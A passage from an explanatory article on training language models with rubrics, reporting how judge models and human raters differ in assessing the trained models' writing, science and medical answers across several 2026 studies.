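The effect also depends on the subject. On comparable measures, training lowered quality by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two judge models that compared answers without a rubric both preferred the trained model's writing in at least 98% of pairs. In science they disagreed. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1%. So whether overall quality appears to rise or fall can depend on which model judges it.

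### Do people prefer the trained models?

Both studies used models to judge overall quality, so they don't show whether people would see the same decline. Evidence from human judges is scarce. *JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that researchers have lacked data in which the same experts both grade work with a rubric and say which of two pieces they prefer.

Some studies ask people to check individual criteria instead. In *RAR^2*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a judge grade each answer five times and found that its verdicts were unstable on more than 40% of the criteria for medical questions. They dropped a criterion from training when its verdicts on the same answer varied too much compared with the differences between answers. In a sample of 100 answers per benchmark, this raised the training signal's agreement with three human experts by 11 to 26 percentage points, to over 95%. This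 gives the model a more reliable training target, but the comparison doesn't show whether experts would prefer the model's answers as a whole.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare whole pieces of writing. They first tested ordinary rubrics on sections of academic papers. Judges using model-written rubrics scored the model-written version above the published human one every time. The rubrics rewarded coverage, so human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose. The researchers then had a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the human sections scored higher, and trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics.

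In blind comparisons with the untrained model, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model's paper sections 16 to 2 and its story continuations 19 to 1. So training on a rubric can improve writing as people rate it, at least when the criteria come from expert work. The researchers didn't compare this model with one trained on ordinary rubrics, so it's unclear how much the revised criteria helped. The stories' rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human author's text scores 10. But the preference counts don't measure how much better the writing got, so we can't tell from them whether it improved as much as the score did.
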